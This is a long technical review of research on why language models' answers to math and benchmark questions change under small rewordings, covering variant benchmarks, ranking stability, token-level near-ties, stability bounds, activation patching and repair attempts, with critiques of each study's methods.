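| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 → 73.8 | 96.8 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 67.6 | 96.3 → 66.5 |

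GPT-OSS-120B's measured accuracy falls 25 points when the numbers in school problems change, which is strange given that GPT-4o lost 0.1 points on GSM-Symbolic and Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3. Faulty variants probably explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have wrong answer keys, so a perfect model would score only about 92% and 83%. They say that filtering out the faulty items changes the drops only modestly, but that is hard to reconcile with such high error rates. If GPT-OSS-120B never matches a wrong key, its chain-of-thought accuracy on the sound MATH variants is 71.8/0.83, or about 86%, and its drop shrinks from 28 points to 13.

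The need to round can also make a variant harder than the original problem. If Maya packs 24 muffins into boxes of 6, she needs 4 boxes. With 25 muffins she needs 5, but a program that only divides returns 4.17, so the solver must now notice that boxes come in whole numbers. When Zhou and colleagues automatically rounded the answers from Llama 3.1 8B's programs, the model's accuracy on GSM8K variants rose from 69.2% to 76.0%.

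The test also stopped reasoning models after 2,048 tokens, which could cut off long solutions. Three models scored 100% on the MATH originals when their final answers were chosen by a vote among ten, which suggests that the selected problems were unusually easy or familiar. If the dataset included only problems that some model had already solved, that selection alone would produce part of the drop.

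### Consistency without correctness?

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the instability by further training Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K problems paired with programs that solve them. In one version, they replaced names and numbers with variables such as "alice_books". The table shows how that version affected Llama's programs on GSM8K.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
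| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Average accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Gap | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Original right, at least one variant wrong | 431 problems | 212 problems |
| Original wrong, at least one variant right | 167 problems | 87 problems |

(The two problem counts come from answers with automatic rounding.)

The trained model treats the versions of a problem more consistently, but the gap between originals and variants barely changes. Zhou and colleagues call this consistency without correctness and conclude that models "learn to fail the same way". They read 20 problems that a trained model consistently failed. The model made the same mistake on every variant of some problems and alternated between a few mistakes on others.

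That conclusion is too strong for GSM8K, because accuracy rose by about 5 points on both originals and variants. The number of problems solved in every version rose more. Before training, Llama solved about 937 of the 1,121 originals but failed at least one variant of 431 of those, leaving about 506 problems (45%) solved in every version. After training, it solved about 777 (69%) in every version. Training reduced errors and concentrated the remaining ones in fewer problems, which the gap in average accuracy between originals and variants can't show.

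Zhou and colleagues' claim about transfer is better supported. When the trained Llama wrote a chain of thought instead of a program, the number of original problems it solved while failing a variant fell only from 611 to 584. Its accuracy on MATH variants fell from 61.6% to 59.9%. The model had become better at writing programs for GSM8K-like problems but showed little sign of a more general skill.

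### Brittlebench: small edits on eight benchmarks

GSM-Symbolic and ReasonAgain change what a problem asks for. Romanou and colleagues instead made edits that should leave every answer the same, and applied them to eight benchmarks: six multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. They grouped the edits into changes to words (such as typos), padding around the prompt, added context (such as an emotional phrase) and paraphrases. For each group they recorded the largest drop that any edit caused. The table gives these drops in percentage points for five of the eight models, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

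| Model | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Changing words lowered every model's accuracy by similar amounts. Model size and quality helped more against padding and added context, where Llama 3.1 8B lost far more accuracy than the others. Pairs of edits lowered accuracy more than single edits did. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points, and reversing the order of the same two edits could change their effect considerably. A loss that large would bring most models close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model was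 no longer usefully answering the question.

These figures are worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical edit. Picking the largest of several drops also makes noise look like harm. If six edits had no effect and each measured drop had an independent error of 2 points, the largest would still average about 2.5 points. But the drops of 7 to 9 points from changes to words are probably real, because each paraphrase figure is also the largest of several, yet for the open models it stays close to zero.

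It is less clear that they are failures of reasoning. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the test mostly measures quick answers. Romanou and colleagues expect GPT-5 to do better with more reasoning. Some edits are also severe, such as adding typos to about half the words.

Romanou and colleagues tested chain of thought with Claude Opus 4.5 on questions edited with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Chain of thought raised accuracy overall but reduced the average drop caused by the edits only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. With one run per prompt, that 0.41-point difference may not be reliable. Reasoning may also be unable to recover much of the loss. If the edits removed needed information from 5% of the questions, and the model then got half of those wrong, it would lose 2.5 points however well it reasoned. Romanou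 and colleagues suggest that the edits damage the reasoning too. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the chains of thought lower on edited questions.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, so these figures don't describe the newest models.

### Can a benchmark still rank models?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose a drop in scores matters only if it affects some models more than others. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each individual edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases.

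That percentage counts any change in the order, including two neighbouring models swapping ranks. Six models form five neighbouring pairs, and if each pair had an independent 18% chance of swapping, at least one would swap 63% of the time. Models with nearly equal scores would also often swap on a new sample of questions. It would be more useful to compare the percentage with how often the order changes when researchers rerun the same prompts or draw new questions, but one run per prompt isn't enough to measure that.

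Rank correlations show the size of the changes better. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving one model down three places gives 0.66. When the prompt contained no solved examples, adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, so the order changed only slightly. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67. Including solved examples raised the correlations to about 0.95 for the first group of changes and 0.73 for padding.

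Padding contains no information about the question, so if adding it greatly changes the order of the models, that is a reason to doubt the ranking. Some of the change could come from how models format their answers, since Hua and colleagues found that a better scorer removed most of the disagreement between prompt templates.

On MMLU and GPQA, over half of the variance in correctness came from differences between edited versions of the same question, while on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC, most of it came from some questions being consistently harder than others. Romanou and colleagues think that modern models have reached similar levels on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in how robust they are to the edits.

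For GPQA, guessing is another possible explanation. If a model guessed among four options on all ten versions of each question, about 90% of the variance in its correctness would fall within questions, even though the edits had no effect. GPQA's questions are hard enough that small models replying with a single letter may be guessing on many of them. Accuracy figures would help distinguish the two explanations, since guessing gives about 25%.

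### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a drop predicts a different pattern of results. The table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for four models that all score 95% when first tested on a benchmark.

| Cause of the drop | Originals, first run | Originals again | Reworded | New numbers, same size | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised problems | 95 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
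| Reliance on familiar wording | 95 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Weak arithmetic | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 85 |
| Lucky first run | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A study that tests only the originals and one kind of variant can't separate these causes. If its variants have larger numbers, for example, the scores of three of the four models drop, two of them by the same amount. A real model's score can also drop for several of these reasons at once.

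**Chance.** Rerunning the original problems shows whether the first score was lucky, and testing more anchors narrows the margin of error. The usual formula may understate that margin. Buran and Čadek find in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that scores from repeated evaluations often vary more than they would if the questions were independent, especially when models work as agents. The calculation for Gemma2-9B indicates no such extra variation in GSM-Symbolic.

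Matching variants to anchors of equal difficulty directly tests whether accuracy falls because the variants are harder. One way to match them is to control for digit load, as Długosz and colleagues do. Another is to run the model's calculations on a computer, but this removes only arithmetic errors and wouldn't help a model that fails to notice when it has to round. People could also solve the originals and variants, since a drop in their accuracy would show that the variants are harder for reasons other than a model's training.

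A model's wrong answers are often more informative than its accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication. A model that makes the same mistake whenever a particular word appears is probably responding to the word, since random errors or harder arithmetic would produce more varied mistakes.

**Memorisation.** The comparison of changed names and changed numbers in GSM-Symbolic is weaker evidence of memorisation than it first appears. A model that has memorised the answer 9 to Maya's problem can still answer correctly when Maya is renamed Tomas, but not when new numbers change the answer. A model with weak arithmetic shows the same pattern if the new numbers are larger. Using new numbers that are no harder than the old ones helps separate the two explanations, because weak arithmetic would then not account for a drop in accuracy.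 The errors also help, because memorisation would explain why a model still answers 9 when the correct answer is 37, and weak arithmetic would not.

Evidence of overfitting is stronger when researchers know which problems a model has trained on. In *MATH-Perturb*, MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell sharply on simple variants of problems from the training set but not on variants of problems from the test set. Neither chance nor harder variants can easily explain this difference. Outsiders don't know what most commercial models were trained on, so researchers write new problems of the same kind instead. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe one such set, GSM1K, which imitates GSM8K's style and difficulty to reveal models that have overfitted to the original.

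A small drop on public variants doesn't rule out memorisation either. The GSM-Symbolic templates and problems have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on the variants as well as the originals. *GSM-SEM*, a framework from May 2026, therefore generates fresh variants on every run. It changes the people, objects and relationships in a problem, and is designed to keep the calculation, answer and approximate difficulty the same. Fresh variants are much harder to memorise, but faulty answer keys become a risk again unless someone checks each new batch.

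## Why can a small change in wording flip an answer?

Changing "She sells 15 muffins" to "Customers bought 15" changes the tokens a language model receives. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each position separately. The resulting lists, called hidden states, differ when the tokens differ. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the text determines the score of every possible next token, so a different hidden state can change which token scores highest. The model continues from that token, so the rest of its reasoning can change too.

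Suppose a model has written "4 × 6 = 24, so she has 24" and only "−" and "+" are plausible next tokens. The table shows what happens when a rewording lowers the lead of "−" over "+" by 0.08.

| | Lead of "−" in score | Probability of "−" | Probability of "+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, anchor | 0.04 | 51% | 49% |
| Near-tie, reworded | −0.04 | 49% | 51% |
| Clear lead, anchor | 3.00 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
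| Clear lead, reworded | 2.92 | 94.9% | 5.1% |

With greedy decoding, the model whose scores were nearly tied now writes "+" and answers 39. The other model still answers 9, although its scores shifted just as much.

Close calls like the first one are rare but hard to avoid in a long solution. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared two ways of calculating the same greedy output that differ only in rounding. Over 30,000 positions, the median gap between the top two scores was 3.0. At all 47 places where rounding changed the text, the gap was 0.023 or less. Only 1.1% of positions had a gap that small. A rewording usually changes the hidden states far more than rounding does, so it can presumably change the top choice even when the gap is wider.

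Some of these choices matter much more than others. On problems from the AIME competition, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the most common forking tokens, where one solution splits into several, were variables, digits and operators such as "=", "−" and "+". Ordinary words and punctuation can matter too. In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and its solution did not count the birthday host. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. They present this as an illustration, not as proof that the one token caused the error.

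A different token often leaves the answer unchanged. Of the texts that diverged from the original in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds later shared a run of at least eight tokens with it. Because different texts can reach the same answer, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) counts agreement between final answers separately from agreement between texts.

### How much change can the leading token withstand?

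Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of how firmly a model is committed to its next token. The work appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, under the title *How Stable is the Next Token?* Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the final hidden state $h$ can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$:

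$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu\rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_j o_j w_j.$$

$o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $w_i$ is its output embedding, the list of numbers that the model multiplies by $h$ to get the token's score. $\mu$ is the average output embedding, weighted by probability. The square root measures how quickly the probabilities change as $h$ moves. If one token has nearly all the probability, $\mu$ is close to that token's embedding and the other tokens have tiny weights, so the bound is large. The bound is small if two tokens with very different embeddings share the probability, because a small movement of $h$ then shifts a lot of probability from one to the other.

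The bound is not the distance to a flip in the leading token. Because each score is a simple product of $w_i$ and $h$, that distance has an exact formula. If $k$ is the leading token and $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, it is

$$\min_{j \neq k} \frac{z_k - z_j}{\lVert w_k - w_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose that the embeddings of "−" and "+" are 1 unit apart for the two anchor rows in the table above. With $\epsilon = 1$, the value Liu and colleagues use, the bound for the near-tie is 2.8, but the exact distance is 0.04, so a movement 70 times smaller than the bound could change the token. For the clear lead, the bound is 15.7 and the exact distance is 3. The bounds are much larger than the exact distances because the formula assumes that the probabilities keep changing at their current rate. This holds only for small movements, and $\epsilon = 1$ is a very large change in a set of probabilities.

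The published correlations show the same problem. On 309 varied prompts, the bound tended to be larger when the gap between the top two scores was smaller (correlation −0.40), and it correlated strongly with the number of tokens that effectively shared the probability (0.95). If a thousand tokens each have a probability of 0.001, moving $h$ slightly barely changes the overall distribution, but it can easily change which token ranks first. The bound made more sense as a safety margin on 360 prompts where the model was confident, where its correlation with the gap was 0.62.

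The bound may still be useful for choosing prompts. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues compared a selection method that favoured prompts that made the correct answer more probable with one that favoured both accuracy and a high bound. Average accuracy was similar, at 70% and 72%, but worst-case accuracy after the prompts were altered was 40% with the first method and 65% with the second. This is better evidence than the paper's before-and-after comparisons, because in those the researchers also improved the prompts for accuracy.

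An answer can be wrong even when its bound is high. On one GSM8K question, the model answered correctly with a bound of 8.2. Adding the clarification "(7 days)" made the answer wrong and raised the bound to 47. With another prompt, the model gave a wrong answer with a bound of about 49,450.

### From one stable token to a stable answer

On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measure the bound just before the first token of the final number, after the model has written its reasoning. If that reasoning ends in "24 + 15 =", the next token, "39", may be extremely stable even though the model's earlier choice of "+" was fragile.

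Two runs write the same text if the top-scoring token has a large enough lead at every step. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves a version of this for one prompt processed under two computing conditions. If no token's score can move by more than $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, the top token's score can fall by at most $\epsilon_t$ while the second-highest rises by at most $\epsilon_t$, so a gap of more than $2\epsilon_t$ guarantees the same choice. When the gap is that large at the first step, both runs write the same first token and start the second step from the same text. The same reasoning applies at each later step if the gap remains large enough. The argument also works for two wordings of a problem, but the scores would move further and few solutions would meet the condition.

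Small risks add up over a long solution. If each of 200 tokens independently has a 99.9% chance of staying the same when the problem is reworded, all of them stay the same 82% of the time. If the chance is 99% per token, this falls to 13%. The answer is less likely to change than these numbers suggest, since many token changes don't affect it.

### Do differences grow or shrink from step to step?

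Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, also from ICLR 2026, model a chain of thought as a series of steps. Each step calculates a new hidden state from the previous one and from the problem, which the model can consult throughout. Let $\delta$ be the size of a change to the problem's embedding and $e_k$ the resulting difference between the hidden states after step $k$. The analysis assumes that each step multiplies the inherited difference by at most $\gamma$ and adds at most $C\delta$:

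$$e_k \le \gamma e_{k-1} + C\delta.$$

Both versions start from the same blank state, so $e_0 = 0$. After one step the difference is at most $C\delta$, after two it is at most $C\delta(1 + \gamma)$, and after three at most $C\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2)$. Adding up the series gives

$$e_k \le C\delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} \qquad (\gamma \neq 1).$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the limit on the difference is simply $kC\delta$. The table shows the limit for $C\delta = 1$.

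| γ | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.10 | 6.51 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 113 | No limit |

When $\gamma$ is below 1, each step shrinks the differences left by earlier steps, but the altered problem keeps adding new ones, so the total levels off at $C\delta/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is above 1, a tiny initial difference can grow without limit. In every row, more steps allow a larger difference.

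Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more steps reduce the effect of a change. Their theorem has an extra term for the difference after the first step, which is at most $A\delta$:

$$e_K \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\right)\delta.$$

This limit falls as $K$ grows only if $A$ is larger than $C/(1-\gamma)$. But the paper starts every chain from the same blank state, so the first step adds at most $C\delta$, and $A$ is at most $C$. The limit therefore rises with $K$ whenever $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For example, with $C = A = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is $1.5\delta$ for one step and $1.75\delta$ for two, and it approaches $2\delta$ as the number of steps grows.

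The paper also claims to prove that even an infinitely long chain can't remove the effect of a change. That doesn't follow from an upper limit on the difference, because a model that always recovers from a rewording would also stay within the limit, with a final difference of zero.

The assumption about $\gamma$ is doubtful too. It has to hold for every pair of hidden states, however close together. If two nearly identical states lie on either side of a tie between "−" and "+", greedy decoding chooses different tokens, and the next steps differ substantially. No finite $\gamma$ can bound that jump. Wang and colleagues estimate values between 0.014 and 0.896 by fitting their formula to measured differences as if the inequality were an equation, which gives a typical rate of growth, not the maximum that the theorem requires. In the theorem, $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the model, but the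 estimates for Llama 3.1 8B range from 0.014 on GPQA to 0.476 on MATH.

The experiments are informative even if the theorem doesn't explain them. Wang and colleagues gave four models questions from MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), using 11 to 29 instructions per model and benchmark, and measured how much the answers to each question varied. On a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different), variation on MATH was 0.475 for Llama 2 7B and 0.097 for Qwen3 8B. Answers varied more when the prompts' embeddings were farther apart (correlation 0.62), though pooling all the models and benchmarks may account for part of this. The questions stayed the same, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of rewording Maya's problem.

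Answers also generally varied less when the chain had more steps. To test this further, the researchers told the models to reason in exactly $K$ steps, for each $K$ from 1 to 16. Variation fell and then levelled off. The models didn't always follow the instruction, so the results are sorted by the number of steps they actually wrote. Chains of different lengths may therefore differ in other ways too. Longer chains could help by giving a model more opportunity to correct a mistake, which the inequality doesn't account for. The benefit may be modest, since chain of thought only slightly reduced the losses from edited questions in *Brittlebench*.

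The paper also predicts, from a simplified model of attention, that a language model is steadier when its embeddings and hidden states are smaller. Choosing a prompt for each question on this basis raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GPQA to 32.3%, compared with 27.6% for the best rival methods. In the other five comparisons, the gain over the best rival ranged from 0 to 3.3 points. This test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the chosen prompts made the answers steadier.

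### Tracing flips inside three models

Theory can show how a difference might spread, but locating a particular flip requires looking inside a model. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) did this with 677 GSM8K problems, replacing the names in 341 and rewriting the number formats in 336, for instance turning "60%" into "60 percent". Three open models answered both versions of each problem with greedy decoding. The table gives flips as a percentage of all pairs, and the last column shows how often restoring internal states from the original problem brought back the right answer.

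| Model | All pairs | New names | New number formats | Flips recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1 | 27.3 | 63.1 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 23.5 | 43.8 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 0 of 60 |

As a share of only the originals each model solved, these rates would be higher.

Han and colleagues don't report flips from wrong to right, accuracy on the original problems or reruns of the same prompt, so it is hard to tell how much harm the new names did. If a model has the same probability $p$ of solving either version, independently, it solves the original but fails the reworded version with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. The flip rates for names are close to or below that ceiling, although reaching it would require a 50% chance of solving every problem. The rates for number formats are well above it, so chance alone can't explain them. A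 rerun on the same machine might have changed nothing. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found that identical greedy reruns changed none of 60 outputs, while carrying out the same calculation in a different way changed 90 of 150.

Changing number formats has a surprisingly large effect. Mistral must have solved at least 63% of those originals and at most 37% of their variants. Scoring could account for part of the gap. If "5 dollars" in a problem leads a model to write "9 dollars" instead of "9", a strict scoring program might mark a correct answer wrong.

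The three models are also small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and old (released in 2024 or earlier). Claude Haiku 4.5's answers flipped far less often in Kutakh's comparison, even though both the names and the numbers changed.

Han and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find where the two versions diverge. This method converts the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the most probable token first differed at layer 9.1 on average for flipped pairs and 11.6 for stable pairs. The gap was also about two layers in the other two models. The researchers also calculated a *Cascading Amplification Index*, the share of later layers in which the difference between the two sets of probabilities grows. It averaged 0.62 for flipped pairs and 0.55 for stable pairs in Mistral, and 0.50 and 0.47 in Qwen.

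Neither measure predicts individual flips well. The best result was an AUC of 0.679, for the index in Mistral, so a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher index than a randomly chosen stable pair about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama-3 and Qwen, the figures were 59% and 56%.

The recoveries in the table come from *activation patching*. While the model processes the variant, the researchers replace its hidden states at one layer with those from the original problem, at the positions where the two texts differ. In Llama-3 there was usually a layer where this restored the right answer, but in Mistral and Qwen there almost never was. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama-3's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck and the other models' failures are spread out.

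However, a successful patch doesn't necessarily locate a fault. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that a successful patch shows the copied state is sufficient to produce a behaviour in the new context. A copied state can also carry the solution. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied single hidden states from a step-by-step solution into a prompt that asked only for the answer, and some of these states made the model answer correctly. Where the state is patched in also matters. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) attributes its large effects to patching the final position of the prompt, the most sensitive place to intervene.

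*Component ablation* tests the models by setting the output of one attention or MLP part to zero. Removing an attention part at some layer restored the right answer in 27 of 60 flips for Mistral and 24 for Qwen. Removing an MLP part did so in 21 flips for Mistral, 29 for Qwen and 46 for Llama-3. Deleting part of a calculation can't supply missing information, so some of these recoveries may come from disturbing a near-tie between answers. Each flip was also tested at 28 or 32 layers and counted as recovered if any one deletion worked. Making the same deletions on problems the model had solved would show how often they turn right answers into wrong ones.

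Han and colleagues call the failures localized in Llama-3, distributed in Mistral and entangled in Qwen. The study includes only one model of each type, so it can't show whether the differences come from architecture, training or something else.

### Repair as a test of the mechanism

Researchers who have found the cause of a class of failures should be able to correct those failures. Han and colleagues tried three repairs. *Steering vectors* add the average difference between the hidden states for originals and variants. *Layer fine-tuning* retrains only the layers that the earlier tests picked out. *ROME*, which they applied only to Qwen, makes a targeted edit to the weights of an MLP.

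| Repair | Llama-3 | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Layer fine-tuning | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) |
| ROME | – | −2 of 180 (−1.1%) | – |

The negative figure means that the edit did more harm than good, and most of the edited answers were malformed.

Llama-3's failures were the easiest to repair, as the researchers had predicted, but its lead over Qwen with steering vectors is only about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. The more important result is that patching recovered 72% of Llama-3's sampled flips, while the best repair recovered 12%. Patching uses the hidden states from the original problem, while a steering vector applies one correction to every problem. The best repair's low recovery rate suggests that most flips don't share a single fault that one correction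 could remove.

The repair figures also count only flipped answers that became correct. A useful repair must leave other answers intact, and it should work on new problems. Qwen's 195 flips and Mistral's 305 are all that these models produced, so none were left for a separate test.

### Instability while the model is writing

A solution can also become unstable when nobody has changed the problem. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, measure this from the next-token probabilities alone. At each step $t$ they calculate

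$$I_t = D_t + H_t.$$

$D_t$ measures how much the probabilities changed from the previous step, and $H_t$ is their entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. A solution's instability strength is its largest $I_t$.

On 300 GSM8K problems, a wrong solution had a higher instability strength than a right one 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and temperature. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and solved between 9% and 43% of the problems. For Llama-3.2-1B, $D_t$ alone predicted errors barely better than chance (AUC about 0.52). The signal in this model comes mainly from its uncertainty, and there is little evidence that sudden changes in its predictions add anything.

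The timing of instability also seemed to matter in a separate run of 100 solutions by the same model. When instability peaked in the first quarter of the text, 46% of answers were correct, compared with 14% when it peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early disturbance leaves the model time to recover. However, instability peaked in the second half in only 14 solutions, so 14% represents two correct answers. Overall accuracy in this run was also about 38%, three times as high as in the main experiment, so the two runs probably differed in ways the researchers did not record.

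A peak in uncertainty may mark a place where a small rewording could change the course of the solution, or it may just mark a hard step, so these results don't explain flips directly. To tell which, researchers could record the gaps between the top two tokens on each anchor, reword the problems, and see whether solutions with narrower gaps flip more often. The signal would still miss errors a model makes confidently. On ReClor, a logical reasoning benchmark where such errors were common, higher instability was associated with correct answers.

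### Tested mechanisms and analogies

Researchers have directly tested some of the steps between a changed word and a changed answer. The rounding experiments show that tiny changes in the scores can switch a near-tied token, and the patching experiments show that restoring certain internal states can reverse some flips in Llama-3. Memorised wording may make a model favour one token over another, but none of these experiments separates that cause from the others.

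Comparisons with chaos have much weaker support. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, as they do in the table above when $\gamma$ is 1.5. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of that growth per step, so it is positive when differences grow. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports Lyapunov exponents and other signs of chaos in the internal states of models that write chains of thought, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the exponent for text generation as not yet measured. Even an undisputed positive exponent would not show that chaos is why rewordings flip answers.

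A model's internal state can be chaotic without the text showing it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a modified 0.5-billion-parameter model that feeds a blend of possible tokens back into itself instead of choosing one. In one experiment, differences between internal states grew by about 9.5% per step, but the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle throughout. An ordinary model turns its internal state into a single token at every step, which can erase a small difference or, when two tokens are almost equally probable, make it much larger.

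Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, describe reasoning as a noisy descent through a continuous landscape, with correct solutions at the lowest points. On this view, a rewording could start the model on a slope that leads to a different answer. The paper lists prompt sensitivity among several behaviours this description might explain, but its experiments test how long models' solutions become during training. The landscape is also continuous, whereas the answer to Maya's problem changes from 9 to 39 at a discrete choice between "−" and "+".
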